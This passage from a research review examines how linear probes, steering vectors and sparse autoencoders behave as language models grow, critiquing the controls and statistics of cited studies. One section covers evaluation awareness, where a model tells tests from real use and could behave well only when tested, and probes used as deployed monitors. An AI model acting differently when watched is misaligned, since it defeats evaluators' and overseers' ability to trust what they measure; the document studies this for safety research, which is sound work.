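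The rate also depends on the task. In Qwen2.5, each doubling multiplied the error by 0.75 for harmful requests and for sycophancy, but by 0.89 for policy violations. The policy labels came from a mix of human votes, lists of categories and AI judges, so label noise could account for part of the slower improvement on that task.

These results are for base models, but deployed monitors are used on post-trained ones. On the truth task, probes had lower errors on the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 than on the base models at every size. With 100,000 labels, the errors were 0.60 to 0.87 times as large as those on the base models. Laws fitted to the base models overestimated the errors on the assistant versions by 0.084 on average. To predict the error for a deployed model, it is therefore better to fit the laws to other post-trained models.

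### Predicting the next larger model

Wu and Wei tested the size law by fitting it to at least three of the smallest models in a family and predicting the error for the next size up. Of 72 predictions at the largest number of labels, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. A straight line through the two largest of the fitted models came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

A margin of 0.02 is fairly generous here, because the measured error was 0.1 or less in 53 of the 72 cases. Neighbouring sizes also have similar errors, so even a crude guess can be close. Wu and Wei therefore counted how many predictions were within 25% of the measured error. The law's predictions were that close in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last one.

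Predicting the whole curve, from 32 labels upwards, was harder, and the laws came within 0.02 in only 47% of cases. They were more useful for extrapolating to much larger models. When Wu and Wei used the three smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict the 32B and 72B models at the largest number of labels, 68% of the predictions were within 0.02, compared with 23% when they assumed no change from the 3B model.

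The laws can also help a developer decide between collecting more labels and using a larger model. Wu and Wei compared these options by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of labels, and tested 45 cases in which one option had a clearly lower product. The laws correctly identified that option in 33 cases, and the best alternative rule did so in 26. The product doesn't include the price of labelling, which could change which option is better.

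### Evaluation awareness

Results are much less consistent for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave well only when tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that the signal grows as a power law with model size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

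The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction at each layer from 203 contrasting prompts, then used it to classify 400 other prompts as tests or ordinary use. For each model, they reported how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5. An AUROC of 0.3 therefore scores the same as 0.7, so a direction that ranks the prompts backwards still counts as a success. They also chose the best layer using the same 400 prompts, which favours deeper models.

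The evidence for a power law is weak. The paper reports no exponent, and three of its four model families had only one or two sizes. The main analysis excludes the Qwen models because of unusual results that the researchers linked to possible exposure to test data. The Qwen scores, reported in an appendix, did not rise with model size.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same two sets of prompts but tested more model sizes per family. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test, a question that random guessing would answer correctly half the time.

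| Model | Probe AUROC, best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 51.5% |

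As model size increased, the probe's score went up and down in Qwen2.5 and fell steadily in Gemma 2. With 400 test prompts, each score varies by roughly 0.025 by chance, so the drop in Gemma 2 is too large to dismiss as noise, but the difference between the two largest Qwen models could be noise. The probe scored highest on Llama 3.2 1B, whose own answers were barely better than guessing and were usable for only 60% of the prompts.

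Manek chose the best layer on the test prompts, a weakness the earlier study shares. The two studies' models overlap only in the Qwen2.5 family, which the earlier study had excluded. Manek's results therefore don't directly contradict the earlier figures for other families, but they rule out a power law that holds for every family.

Both studies computed a direction on one set of prompts and applied it to a very different set. A low score could mean that the model does not distinguish tests from ordinary use, or only that the direction does not transfer to the new prompts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that such directions often fail to transfer. Four contrastive directions, used as probes to predict when a model would produce a particular marker, had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks. One reached 0.931 on one benchmark but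 did worse than chance on another. Evidence from one set of test prompts therefore cannot establish how evaluation awareness in general changes with model size.

### Problem difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty of a problem. The difficulty labels came from human results for AMC mathematics competitions and Codeforces programming contests, and from other language models' results for GSM8K school mathematics problems. They scored the probes by ρ, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and fitted a power law in model size to 1 − ρ.

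| Problems | Highest ρ | Exponent | Remaining gap after each doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 0.88 | 0.045 | × 0.97 |
| Codeforces | 0.81 | 0.066 | × 0.96 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.020 | × 0.99 |

These trends are shallow, and size explains little of the difference between models. It accounts for 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the remaining gap for AMC, and only 12% for GSM8K. Among the Qwen2.5 base models, the AMC score was 0.843 at 1.5B, 0.838 at 7B and 0.855 at 32B, and only the 72B model stood out, at 0.874. Among the Qwen3 assistants, the 4B model scored higher than the 32B (0.871 and 0.852).

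Post-training sometimes made a much larger difference than size. On Codeforces, probes on the base versions of Llama 3.1 scored 0.624 at 8B and 0.649 at 70B, while a probe on the assistant version of the 70B model scored 0.811. Part of this difference could come from the prompt, because Lugoloobi and Russell put every problem into a chat format, which may suit assistants better than base models.

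Each source had only 500 questions, split into five parts so that each probe trained on 400 and predicted the other 100. Every model's activations have more entries than a probe had training questions, so the probes could easily fit noise. Lugoloobi and Russell also chose the best layer and token position using the same scores they reported. Deeper models have more layers to choose from, which could by itself produce a small upward trend.

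### Wider layers and more knowledge

In Wu and Wei's study, the last-token probe has 896 weights for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 8,192 for the largest. Probes on larger models needed fewer labels and did better on new examples. Overfitting from the extra weights should have increased the number of labels needed, so it is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. With a million labels, adding a hidden layer of 256 units to the last-token probe made almost no difference to AUROC.

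A wider activation may still help by giving the probe more information to combine. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B allow a partial test because both have a width of 5,120. On the truth task, the last-token probe had almost the same half-way count on both models, 65 and 63. This fits the idea that width, more than the number of parameters, determines how many labels a probe needs. But on the other five tasks, the all-layer probe needed fewer labels on the 32B model for every target error that both models reached. The 32B model also has more layers, which gave that probe a third more weights, so the comparison is inconclusive.

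Wu and Wei also compared how well different measures of size predict the error of a model left out of the fit. Across all six tasks, width predicted it nearly as well as parameter count, and on the truth task alone width did better, so their results can't separate the effect of model size from that of activation width. Reducing every model's activations to the same number of entries before training the probe would be a more direct test.

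However, width cannot be the only cause. The assistant versions of Qwen2.5 have lower probe errors than the base models at the same width, and error also fell during the training of OLMo-3 7B, whose width never changed.

Larger models also store more facts. The truth task includes obscure people and places, and a model that has no information about Bruce Darnell cannot represent whether a statement about his military service is true. A probe may therefore have a lower error on a larger model because that model has learned more facts, even if the larger and smaller models represent the facts they have learned equally clearly.

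The sycophancy task was meant to reduce this problem. Wu and Wei kept only facts for which the assistant version of Qwen2.5-0.5B accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. Error fell faster with model size on these facts than on the full truth task, which seems to be evidence against knowledge as the main cause. But only about 72,000 of the 576,000 pairs in the truth dataset passed this filter, or 12%. A model that ignored the facts and randomly answered "yes" 85% of the time would pass about 13%, so many of the facts that passed may have been lucky guesses. A stronger test would ask about each fact in several ways and compare models only on facts that all of them consistently get right.

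Even a very low probe error would not show that a model uses the property. Wu and Wei did not intervene on the activations, and in Manek's study several models with high probe scores could not identify tests when asked. Lugoloobi and Russell intervened along their difficulty direction, but only in one 1.5-billion-parameter model. None of these studies shows whether a direction's effect on behaviour increases with its probe score.

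### Missing controls

Wu and Wei state that they ran no control tasks, so their study does not measure selectivity. They also tested no untrained networks, and their earliest checkpoint is from step 10,000 of OLMo-3 7B's training. The two 2025 studies report neither check.

This matters less for the truth task, because an untrained network contains no facts about military service and its probe should do little better than chance on most questions. Wu and Wei's single-layer results are consistent with this: the last-token probe at the first layer had an error of 0.40 to 0.48, even with 100,000 labels. Test questions about people's given names are one exception, because the spelling helps. A classifier that reads only the text reached an AUROC of 0.85 on those.

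With harmful requests, however, the words that differ within a pair can themselves suggest harm. Wu and Wei tried to balance these words between the harmful and harmless sides, but did not fully succeed. Out of roughly 520,000 pairs, those with "never" only on the harmful side still outnumbered those with it only on the harmless side by about 7,400. A probe on an untrained network could learn such cues from a million labels, and a wider network might preserve them better.

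The untrained-network baseline matters most for problem difficulty. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model already scored 0.839 on AMC, close to the highest score of 0.884. Harder competition problems may be longer or use different vocabulary, and a probe could detect those differences without any information about the mathematics. If an untrained network scored 0.80, most of the result would come from the text of the questions.

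Even without these baselines, the measured trends can help someone plan a monitor, since a monitor only has to work on new examples. Showing that larger models have learned a clearer representation would also require the probe's score on an untrained model of each size.

Li and Kim (2026) used stricter controls in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, a study of 25 models that included nine sizes of Pythia from 14M to 12B. They computed a difference-in-means direction from 1,600 sentences that linguists had used as examples and applied it to 67 other sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A probe succeeded on a set if its accuracy was at least 5 percentage points higher than that of probes with shuffled labels and the difference was statistically significant. Model size was the best predictor of the success rate, which ranged from 13% in Pythia-14M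 to 94% in Qwen3-14B.

Shuffled labels are a weak control here because they cannot help a probe classify new sentences, so probes trained on them should score about 50% at any model size. In a second experiment, Li and Kim ran a more demanding check by testing probes at the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where nothing is wrong yet. The probes found no signal in any of the 25 models, even though the largest have far wider activations than the smallest. This is good evidence that width alone does not produce the trend, although the study did not include untrained networks.

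Li and Kim then compared the probe with the model's own probabilities by measuring how often each scored the grammatical sentence in a pair higher. In small models, the probabilities were more accurate, by up to 13 percentage points. In large models, the difference was smaller, and sometimes the probe was more accurate, by up to 7 points. Small models therefore distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than their probe scores suggest. The probe improves with model size partly because larger models are better at grammar, and partly because grammar is easier to read from their last layer, where Li and Kim placed their probes.

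## Whether larger models are easier or harder to steer

A property that is easier to read in a larger model may be no easier to control. Researchers test control by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it generates text. In published results, steering worked less well in larger Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models, but a study of Pythia found more steerable concepts as size increased. These studies measured quite different things, and together they do not establish a general trend.

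### Making and applying a steering vector

A common method, contrastive activation addition, uses pairs of texts in which one shows the target behaviour and the other its opposite. The researcher averages the differences between the paired activations, which gives the difference-in-means direction, and adds it to the residual stream as the model runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × steering vector

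A negative strength pushes the model away from the behaviour. Unlike an interchange intervention, steering adds the same vector whatever the input.

The researcher also has to choose which layers to add the vector to, and the best ones may not be at the same relative depth in every model. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) used attention to estimate which layers carry information about a concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, these were mostly layers 5 to 20 of 32. In Llama 3.3 70B, they were mainly a small group of early layers, and in Qwen2.5 14B and 32B they were near the end.

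The effect of a given steering strength depends on the length of the activation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Adding a vector of length 5 changes an activation of length 50 by 10%, but changes one of length 200 by only 2.5%. The same strength can therefore have a much weaker effect in one model than in another.

Effective steering vectors can also be far larger than natural changes in activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs in the past tense and a Llama model to translate words into Spanish. Their vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between activations with and without a clear demonstration of the task. Vectors scaled down to that natural size had almost no effect. The two cases differ in task as well as model, but they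 show that a strength chosen for one setting might suit another poorly.

Researchers measure steering success in several ways. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the change in the gap between the model's scores for two answers, the share of inputs for which steering moves that gap in the wrong direction, and a summary of the effect over seven steering strengths. A vector can have a large average effect and still shift the model's answers the wrong way on many inputs. For longer responses, researchers usually have another language model rate how clearly the text shows the intended behaviour and how coherent it is.

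### Results from Llama 2, Pythia and OLMo 2

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2024) steered chat models on multiple-choice questions in which one answer refuses a request and the other complies. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) steered Pythia models towards single words, such as "Europe" instead of "Asia". *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) steered two OLMo 2 models to write longer responses that were toxic, sycophantic, hallucinated or unfaithful to a source text, for use as training data for safety classifiers.

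| Study | Models | Score | Where and how strongly | Result with increasing size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 chat: 7B, 13B, 70B | Change in how often the model chooses an answer | One layer at a time; average length of the difference vectors | Peak effect falls |
| Billa | Pythia: 160M, 410M, 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | Change in the probability of one word | One layer at a time; the difference-in-means vector | More concepts count as steerable, but the measured effect is uneven |
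| Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo 2: 7B, 32B | Combined rating of success, coherence and diversity | All layers; the same ten strengths for both models | The smaller model usually does better |

In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested hundreds of concepts and concluded that "newer, larger models are more steerable". Because the larger models in that comparison were also newer, better training methods could account for some or all of the improvement.

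#### The Llama 2 curve

Ali and colleagues summarised the decline with an exponential curve, where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

For the 7B model, e^(−2.94) is 0.053, so the curve gives 0.081 + 0.127 = 0.208. The table shows the values for all three sizes and the number of layers after the best steering layer, which was about 40% of the way through each model.

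| Model | Value of the curve | Layers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.208 | 19 |
| 13B | 0.091 | 24 |
| 70B | 0.081 | 48 |

About 92% of the decline happens between 7B and 13B. The apparent scaling law therefore depends mostly on the difference between these two models, and anything unusual about the 7B model would change it a lot.

The fit also cannot test whether the decline is exponential. The curve has three adjustable constants and there appear to be only three data points, so it could pass through them almost regardless of how the effect depends on size. A power law, y = 0.081 + 349 × x^(−4.07), gives the same three values. At 3 billion parameters, however, the exponential gives 0.76 and the power law gives 4.1. A change in probability cannot exceed 1, so the power law's value is impossible. The exponential also exceeds 1 below about 2.3 billion parameters, so neither curve is a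 sound basis for predicting the effect at other sizes.

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. The results don't fit this explanation well. The effect more than halves from 7B to 13B, though only 5 more layers follow the vector, but barely changes from 13B to 70B, which adds another 24.

The decline may still be real. Ali and colleagues reported results from the best of 80 layers for the 70B model and the best of 32 for the 7B model. Having more layers to choose from should have favoured the larger model, yet its peak was lower.

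#### What "steerable" means in the Pythia results

Billa counted 5 of 23 concepts as steerable in Pythia-160M and 9 of 23 in Pythia-6.9B, based on a measure of the unsteered model rather than on the effect of steering. This measure, called linear accuracy here, is the share of prompts for which the correct word ranks first when the model's final output step is applied to the activation at an earlier layer. A concept counts as steerable if its linear accuracy is above 10% at the best layer.

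| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak linear accuracy | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Concepts counted as steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average change in the target word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

Linear accuracy rises with each increase in model size, although it nearly levels off after 2.8B. The measured effect of steering more than triples between 160M and 410M, but falls at 1B and then recovers to roughly the 410M value. The smallest model is clearly the hardest to steer, but there is little sign of improvement over the 17-fold increase in size from 410M.

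As with probes for truth, larger models may score higher simply because they know more of the answers. In Gemma-2-2B, linear accuracy on five types of task was between 0.47 and 0.95 for prompts the model answered correctly and between 0 and 0.17 for the others. The growing count in Pythia could therefore reflect better knowledge of continents and materials, not a change in how easily a vector can control what the model knows.

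#### The two OLMo 2 models

Deshpande and colleagues scored steering by the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, which is low if any one of them is low. They tested four concepts with four ways of computing the steering vector. The 7B model scored higher than the 32B model in 14 of the 16 combinations. The difference was statistically significant in 10 combinations, 8 favouring the 7B model and 2 favouring the 32B model.

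This is good evidence about these two models under one set of strengths but weaker evidence about size, because two models are too few to show a trend, as Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also appears to pool all ten strengths instead of comparing the models at their best strengths. If the 32B model works well only in a narrow range of strengths, pooling would lower its average even if its best responses were as good as the other model's.

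Steering every layer makes model sizes harder to compare, because the 32B model has 64 layers and the 7B model has 32, so the same strength adds twice as many vectors to the larger model. Whether this is a stronger push depends on the lengths of the vectors and activations. Using a method that scales every vector to length 1, Deshpande and colleagues found that a strength of 0.7 at all layers of the 7B model produced about as useful a dataset as a strength of 9 at a single layer. Small pushes therefore seem to accumulate over layers, and a fair comparison would require tuning the strength separately for each model.

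### Why the results disagree

The studies cover different ranges of model size. Billa's largest Pythia model has 6.9 billion parameters, about as many as the smallest models in the other two studies. Steering could become easier up to a few billion parameters and harder after that, in which case the results would not conflict. The uneven effects in Pythia only weakly support the idea that steering becomes easier at first.

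The tasks also require different abilities. A model can be steered towards "Europe" only if it associates the prompts with continents, and the smallest Pythia models may not. Even the smallest Llama 2 chat model can refuse a request, so extra knowledge is less likely to help. In a longer response, the vector also has to change the text without making it incoherent or repetitive. Steering a larger model could therefore work better for single words and worse for whole responses.

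Post-training may contribute to the Llama 2 result. Pythia models are base models, while developers trained the Llama 2 chat models to refuse harmful requests. Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it at all three sizes, and suggest that post-training had already moved the models close to maximum refusal. If a model chooses the refusing answer 95% of the time, steering towards refusal can add at most 5 percentage points. The fitted curve gives one peak per model and does not separate the two directions, so it cannot show how much this limit affects the result. Steering base and chat versions of each size on the same questions would help to measure its effect.

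The steering method can matter more than any of the reported differences between model sizes. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on the 512 concepts from earlier work by Beaglehole and colleagues. They varied only the token whose activations were used to compute the steering vector, choosing among four tokens in the marker that opens the assistant's reply. With the token used in the earlier work, they successfully steered the model towards 49.3% of the concepts. Choosing the token separately at each layer raised this to 78.2%.

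The best token also depended on the type of concept. For fears, such as a fear of marriage, one token gave 74.5% success and another gave 10.3%. For moods, the first gave 72.5% and the second gave 99.0%. A token chosen using a small model may not suit a large one, as with the penalty on a probe's weights.

With further improvements, the method succeeded for about 95% of the concepts in the 8B model, and it also improved steering in the 70B model. In a smaller test with 25 concepts, steering all available layers worked best in the 8B model. In the 70B model, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, but steering half of them worked nearly as well. These results count against the idea that very large models are generally hard to steer, but they don't show that the 70B model is easier to steer, because success rates this high leave little room for differences between models.

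Larger models may also recover from steering while they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something unrelated. They set the strength separately for each vector so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 on average. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. This happened in 3.8% of its trials, but in less than 1% for each of the other models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. No such restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering.

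A recovery rate of 3.8% is too low to explain a large drop in the average effect of steering, but the true rate could be higher because the measure doesn't count models that return to the topic without announcing it. McKenzie and colleagues could not separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training, and they steered the 70B model at a relatively earlier layer than the others. When they gave the unsteered 70B model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did, so much of the initial self-correction appears to be a response to the text already written.

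The choice of strength mattered a lot in the same experiments. When McKenzie and colleagues set the strength separately for each vector, the 70B model restarted in 7.4% of trials, counting restarts whether or not the new answer was better. When they gave every vector the same strength, the rate was at most 2.7% across the ten strengths they tried, because some vectors were then too strong for the model to write coherently and others were too weak to divert it.

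### Predicting which concepts will respond

Billa used linear accuracy mainly to predict which concepts a vector can affect. The reasoning starts from the model's output step, C, which converts an activation h into a score for every possible next word. If this step is roughly linear, adding a steering vector d gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Steering should work if C(d) gives the target word a high score. High linear accuracy indicates that the model already represents the concept in a form its output step can use.

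To test this, Billa built 25 sets of prompts, matched in format and size, with two possible answers each, such as "metal" or "wood". In each of five models, 23 or 24 of the sets were usable, and the rank correlation between peak linear accuracy and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. The correlation was only 0.18 in an earlier group of tasks that varied in format and number of answers. Peak linear accuracy therefore works best for comparing concepts within a uniform test.

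Part of the high correlation comes from concepts with almost no linear accuracy and almost no steering effect. The measure is useful for separating these from the rest, but that doesn't show it can rank the concepts that do respond to steering. Billa therefore repeated the analysis using only concepts with a linear accuracy above 0.1.

| Model | Correlation, all matched concepts | Correlation, linear accuracy above 0.1 | Concepts above 0.1 |
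|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 12 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 14 |

Billa concludes that the prediction becomes more reliable with size. Within Pythia, the correlation over all concepts rises from 0.42 at 160M to 0.86 at 2.8B and 6.9B. But in the stricter comparison, the smallest of the five models has the highest correlation, so the differences could come from the model family rather than size. The samples are also small. With nine concepts, a correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9.

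Linear accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B predicted steering effects in Llama-3.1-8B with a correlation of 0.85, so a researcher could screen concepts on a small model with less compute. This helps predict which concepts will respond better than others, but not how large the effects will be in the bigger model.

High probe accuracy is a much poorer guide to where steering will work. In Gemma-2-2B, probes classified the target answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences such as days of the week, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering, which linear accuracy correctly identified. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had almost no effect on any of the five main tasks.

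Linear accuracy has an advantage on single words because the prediction and the steering effect both depend on the same output step. Longer behaviours may not correspond to any one word. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and public figures. They found almost no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the separation between positive and negative examples. This is a different measure from Billa's, so the two results are compatible, but there is still no simple predictor for open-ended behaviour.

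The type of behaviour roughly predicts how well steering works. In Bas and Novak's study, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits, slightly above prompting the same model. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. A vector may strengthen a general tendency without supplying the facts needed to imitate a person such as Marie Curie. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that steering was most reliable for traits that affect a text's overall structure and style, and least reliable for styles that are unusual or appear only in particular places. Comparisons across model sizes should therefore use the same mix of behaviours.

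### Side effects

Stronger steering usually damages other aspects of the output. Bas and Novak found that as steering strength increased, the target behaviour became more pronounced and then less so, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across their trials, steered responses averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting. Deshpande and colleagues found that in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, responses to different prompts also became more alike as strength increased.

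These side effects make an effect size hard to interpret by itself. A vector may have a greater effect in one model only because it is longer and disrupts more of the model's output. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa measured how far each vector shifted the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. Across 27 concepts, the correlation between this shift and the vector's length was 0.96.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured side effects most thoroughly, using the post-trained 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. They rated how clearly responses expressed a concept from 0 to 2, and combined eleven measures of harm, covering fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety, into an average loss. The method they highlight, A-PSR, learns its vectors and adjusts their strength for each token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the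 9B model, with average losses of 0.11 and 0.12. The gain in concept score relative to the average loss was therefore almost the same at both sizes.

A-PSR steers all layers, so this comparison does not depend on choosing equivalent layers in the two models. For methods that steer a single layer, Yang and colleagues used layer 20 in both models. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the 2B model but 48% of the way through the 9B model, so differences between the two models' results with these methods could come from relative depth as well as size.

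Simple vectors had a worse trade-off. In a test of 50 concepts on the 2B model, difference-in-means raised the concept score by 0.31 points but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26, all on a scale from 0 to 2. Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. At both model sizes, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more harm on the combined measure.

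## Explaining neurons and sparse autoencoder features in larger models

Probes and steering vectors start from a property that the researcher has already named, such as grammatical number. Other methods look for meaningful units first and then describe them. These units can be individual neurons, which are single values inside an MLP layer, or the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The results are harder to compare across model sizes than probe results, because the researcher also has to choose how to write and score the descriptions and, for an SAE, how large and sparse to make the dictionary.

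### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of values, one for each dictionary entry, and most of these are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the values and the entries' directions:

reconstruction = constant vector + value₁ × direction₁ + value₂ × direction₂ + …

Training reduces the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original activation. It also has to keep few entries active, because an SAE that used hundreds of entries for every token could reconstruct the activation without any single entry having a clear meaning. Earlier SAEs added a penalty on the sum of the values (an L1 penalty), which also shrinks the values that remain. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used TopK, which keeps only the k largest values. At the same sparsity, TopK reconstructed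 activations better than the L1 penalty did.

Dictionary size limits how many directions the SAE can store, and k limits how many it can use at once. Increasing either lowers the reconstruction error but also changes the entries. A larger dictionary may replace one general entry with several specific ones. Some entries stop responding to any input during training, so the nominal size can overstate how many are in use. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of entries stopped responding without countermeasures, but only 7% did with them in a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4.

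### Scoring a description

Researchers score descriptions of neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features the same way, by how well a language model can predict activations from the descriptions. In the older version of this test, the model estimates the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the true values. In the newer version, called detection, the model only judges whether the neuron or feature is active, and the score is accuracy or AUROC.

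Descriptions that are too broad can score well. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" fits every active case, and few randomly chosen inactive passages contain the word, so the mistake rarely lowers the score. They warn that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. One remedy is to use harder inactive passages, in which another feature with a similar direction is active.

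### Description scores by model size

In the first large test, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and score the descriptions by correlation. When they applied the method to models of different sizes, average scores fell as the models grew. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, tested nine vision models with human participants. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the task easier.

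Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a low score may reflect the choice of unit more than the model. Newer results for SAE features are more favourable, at least within Pythia. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs at the middle layer of ten models, with 64 active features and a dictionary four times the model's width. For eight of the models, they used detection to score descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features. Two language models took turns as describer and judge, and the table gives the AUROC for each arrangement.

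| Model | Random inactive passages | Harder inactive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.723, 0.704 | 0.641, 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773, 0.734 | 0.668, 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812, 0.791 | 0.700, 0.713 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832, 0.786 | 0.708, 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833, 0.777 | 0.675, 0.675 |

Scores rise with model size in Pythia, under both arrangements and with both kinds of passage, but are flat or slightly lower in the larger Gemma model. The Pythia trend is weak evidence that larger models are easier to interpret, because the dictionary also grows with the model, from 3,072 entries to 16,384. Heap and colleagues found that scores also rise with size in networks with random parameters, which Delisle and Tan did not include.

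Width alone may also raise neurons' scores. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models that differed only in MLP width. Detection accuracy for 100 neurons was 0.565 in the narrowest model, 0.605 with MLPs four times as wide, and 0.667 with MLPs 32 times as wide, though the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring results overlap. Another model with the widest MLPs, but only eight active neurons allowed per layer, reached 0.866, so sparsity made more difference than width.

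### Dictionary size and reconstruction error

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, with k fixed at 32. Larger models needed more dictionary entries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

For GPT-4 itself, they fitted a formula for the error with n entries, k of them active:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k × log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

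An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation. With 32 active entries, the formula gives an error of 0.36 for a dictionary of 1 million entries and 0.30 for one of 16 million. About 0.20 of each error comes from the second term, which doesn't depend on dictionary size. The formula covers only GPT-4 and cannot predict how many entries a model of another size would need.

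Larger dictionaries also need more training data. A tenfold larger dictionary took about 4.0 times as many tokens to converge in GPT-2 Small and 4.5 times as many in GPT-4. If a researcher trains every SAE on the same amount of text, those for the largest models may be the furthest from convergence.

An SAE with low reconstruction error can still leave out much of what the model uses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from the 16-million-entry SAE, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a common alternative measure, which compares this rise in loss with the rise caused by setting the activations to zero.

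#### Entries that accumulate on curved features

More entries do not always mean more features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as the division of a fixed number of entries among the features in the data. The SAE minimises

total loss = Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when it has nᵢ entries. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one entry, so a dictionary of N entries finds the N most common features.

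Some features vary along a curve. If the days of the week lie on a circle, for example, the SAE can cover that circle with a few entries, or with many that each respond to a shorter arc. In a small experiment, the loss kept falling until dozens of entries covered a single circle. An SAE may therefore lower its loss more by adding entries to a common curved feature than by representing a rare new one.

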